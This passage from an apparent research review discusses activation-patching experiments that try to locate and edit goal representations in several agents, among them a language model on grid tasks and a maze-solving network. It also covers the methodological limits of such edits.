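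To look for a causal effect, the researchers made pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, and kept only pairs in which no move was best on both grids. They then copied activity from the language model's run on one grid into its run on the other, at an early, a middle or a late layer. They copied the activity for the whole grid, for the changed squares alone, or for the points just before or just after the model's reasoning. None of the 456 single-layer edits changed the model's move.

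Copying the activity of all the layers at once did change the model's move, provided the researchers copied it for the text of the grid or for the last piece of text before the move. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the edit left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so copying activity did not in itself disrupt the model.

The difference probably arises partly because later parts of the text can draw on earlier parts at every layer. If an experimenter replaces the grid's activity at the middle layer, the original grid is still available from the layers below. Replacing the activity at every layer prevents this, but it is almost the same as giving the model a different prompt, so it reveals little about where the goal's location is stored. The edits made just after the reasoning faced another obstacle, because the model's move is usually determined by then and the written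 reasoning is still available to it.

The single-layer result therefore shows that a decoder can find the goal's location in one layer, even though changing that layer does not redirect the model. It does not show that the model lacks a representation of the goal, and it gives little support to any of the three readings. The result also comes from one model that was already well behind the leading ones by late 2026, and the same edits might have different effects in others.

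### Natural activity in an unnatural mixture

The experiments differ in how the agents receive their goals, how natural the inserted activity was, and whether the experimenters could change the target without changing the map.

| Agent | Dedicated goal input | Inserted activity | Target and map edited separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell agent | Yes, a saved location code | A complete natural code | Yes, the grid network does not receive the goal code |
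| Maze-solving network | No, cheese is part of the picture | Natural channels in a mixed state, or a hand-set value | Partly, the 11 channels mostly track cheese |
| Heist agent | No, objects are part of the picture | An artificial offset, or zeros within the normal range | Not shown |
| Blind agents | Yes, coordinates | A complete natural memory | Yes, memory and coordinates are separate |
| Language model agent | No, a letter in the prompt | Natural activity from another grid | Not by editing a single layer |
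| Goal-similarity agent | Yes, a goal code | The goal's code assigned to another place | No, changing a place's code also changes its appeal |

Copying activity from another run of the same network can still produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural states for some category lie within a circle of radius r centred at the origin, and two of them are at (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre.

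Copying 11 channels into the maze network creates this kind of mixture, because the other 117 still come from a picture with the cheese in its original place. The network may receive conflicting evidence about where the cheese is, which could be one reason the edits redirect it less well than real cheese does. The grid cell agent's substituted goal code was a complete pattern from one place, so the slot itself held no such mixture.

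Grant and colleagues treat a departure from natural activity as harmless if the rest of the network does not respond to it, and as misleading if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. In the misleading case, the edit can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which editing part of a network's activity worked by activating a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is.

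This worry applies most to the Heist offset. Adding 4.8 everywhere may work by imitating a later stage of the game, or through a quirk in how later layers respond to unusually high activity. The zeros are stronger evidence because the network itself produces near-zero activity in regions where the agent has finished.

### What the goal slot makes easy

Because the goal has a dedicated slot, the experimenter can skip most of the search for where it is stored. The policy network receives direct information about the saved goal only through the same 256 inputs, so replacing them leaves no second copy in another input. The code recorded at any place the agent visits can serve as the replacement, and the edit doesn't change the agent's estimate of its own position.

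Each of these advantages comes from the agent's design rather than from what it learned. The maze-solving network learned to extract the cheese's location from a picture and represented it in several channels, so an edit to only some of them conflicts with the rest. The experimenters also had to find these channels by eye and could not be sure they had found them all.

The language model may not have just one goal to edit. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of the grids, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs, although the prompt asked only for the shortest route to G. When two equally short routes led to G and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, replacing the represented location of G would not change the model's attraction to keys.

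A separate goal input makes the goal easy to replace, but it doesn't show which properties of the goal code the agent uses. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots with separate inputs for their present state and their goal. They described each goal by its exact path distances from up to 256 landmarks, then trained agents on versions of this code with increasing noise. In a large maze, the heaviest noise in the long distances partly reversed the code's ranking of faraway goals, yet success fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points, which was not a reliable difference. With one of the learning methods, adding a richer code for the robot's own position raised success from 32% to 84%.

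The agents may still have used their goal codes. The noise stayed the same throughout training, so each goal kept a stable code that the agent could learn as a label. Replacing one goal's code with another's after training could still send such an agent to the wrong place. The grid cell agent may also have used the code as a label, even though it went directly to the substituted place.

In a network without a slot for the goal, a failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong units, left other copies of the goal in place or created a mixture that the network cannot use. Testing the same edit on an agent with a known goal input would help calibrate the method. Suppose that replacing the code in such an agent's slot redirected it, but copying activity from one layer of its policy network did not. A similar failure in a language model would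 then be little evidence of whether the model represents a goal.
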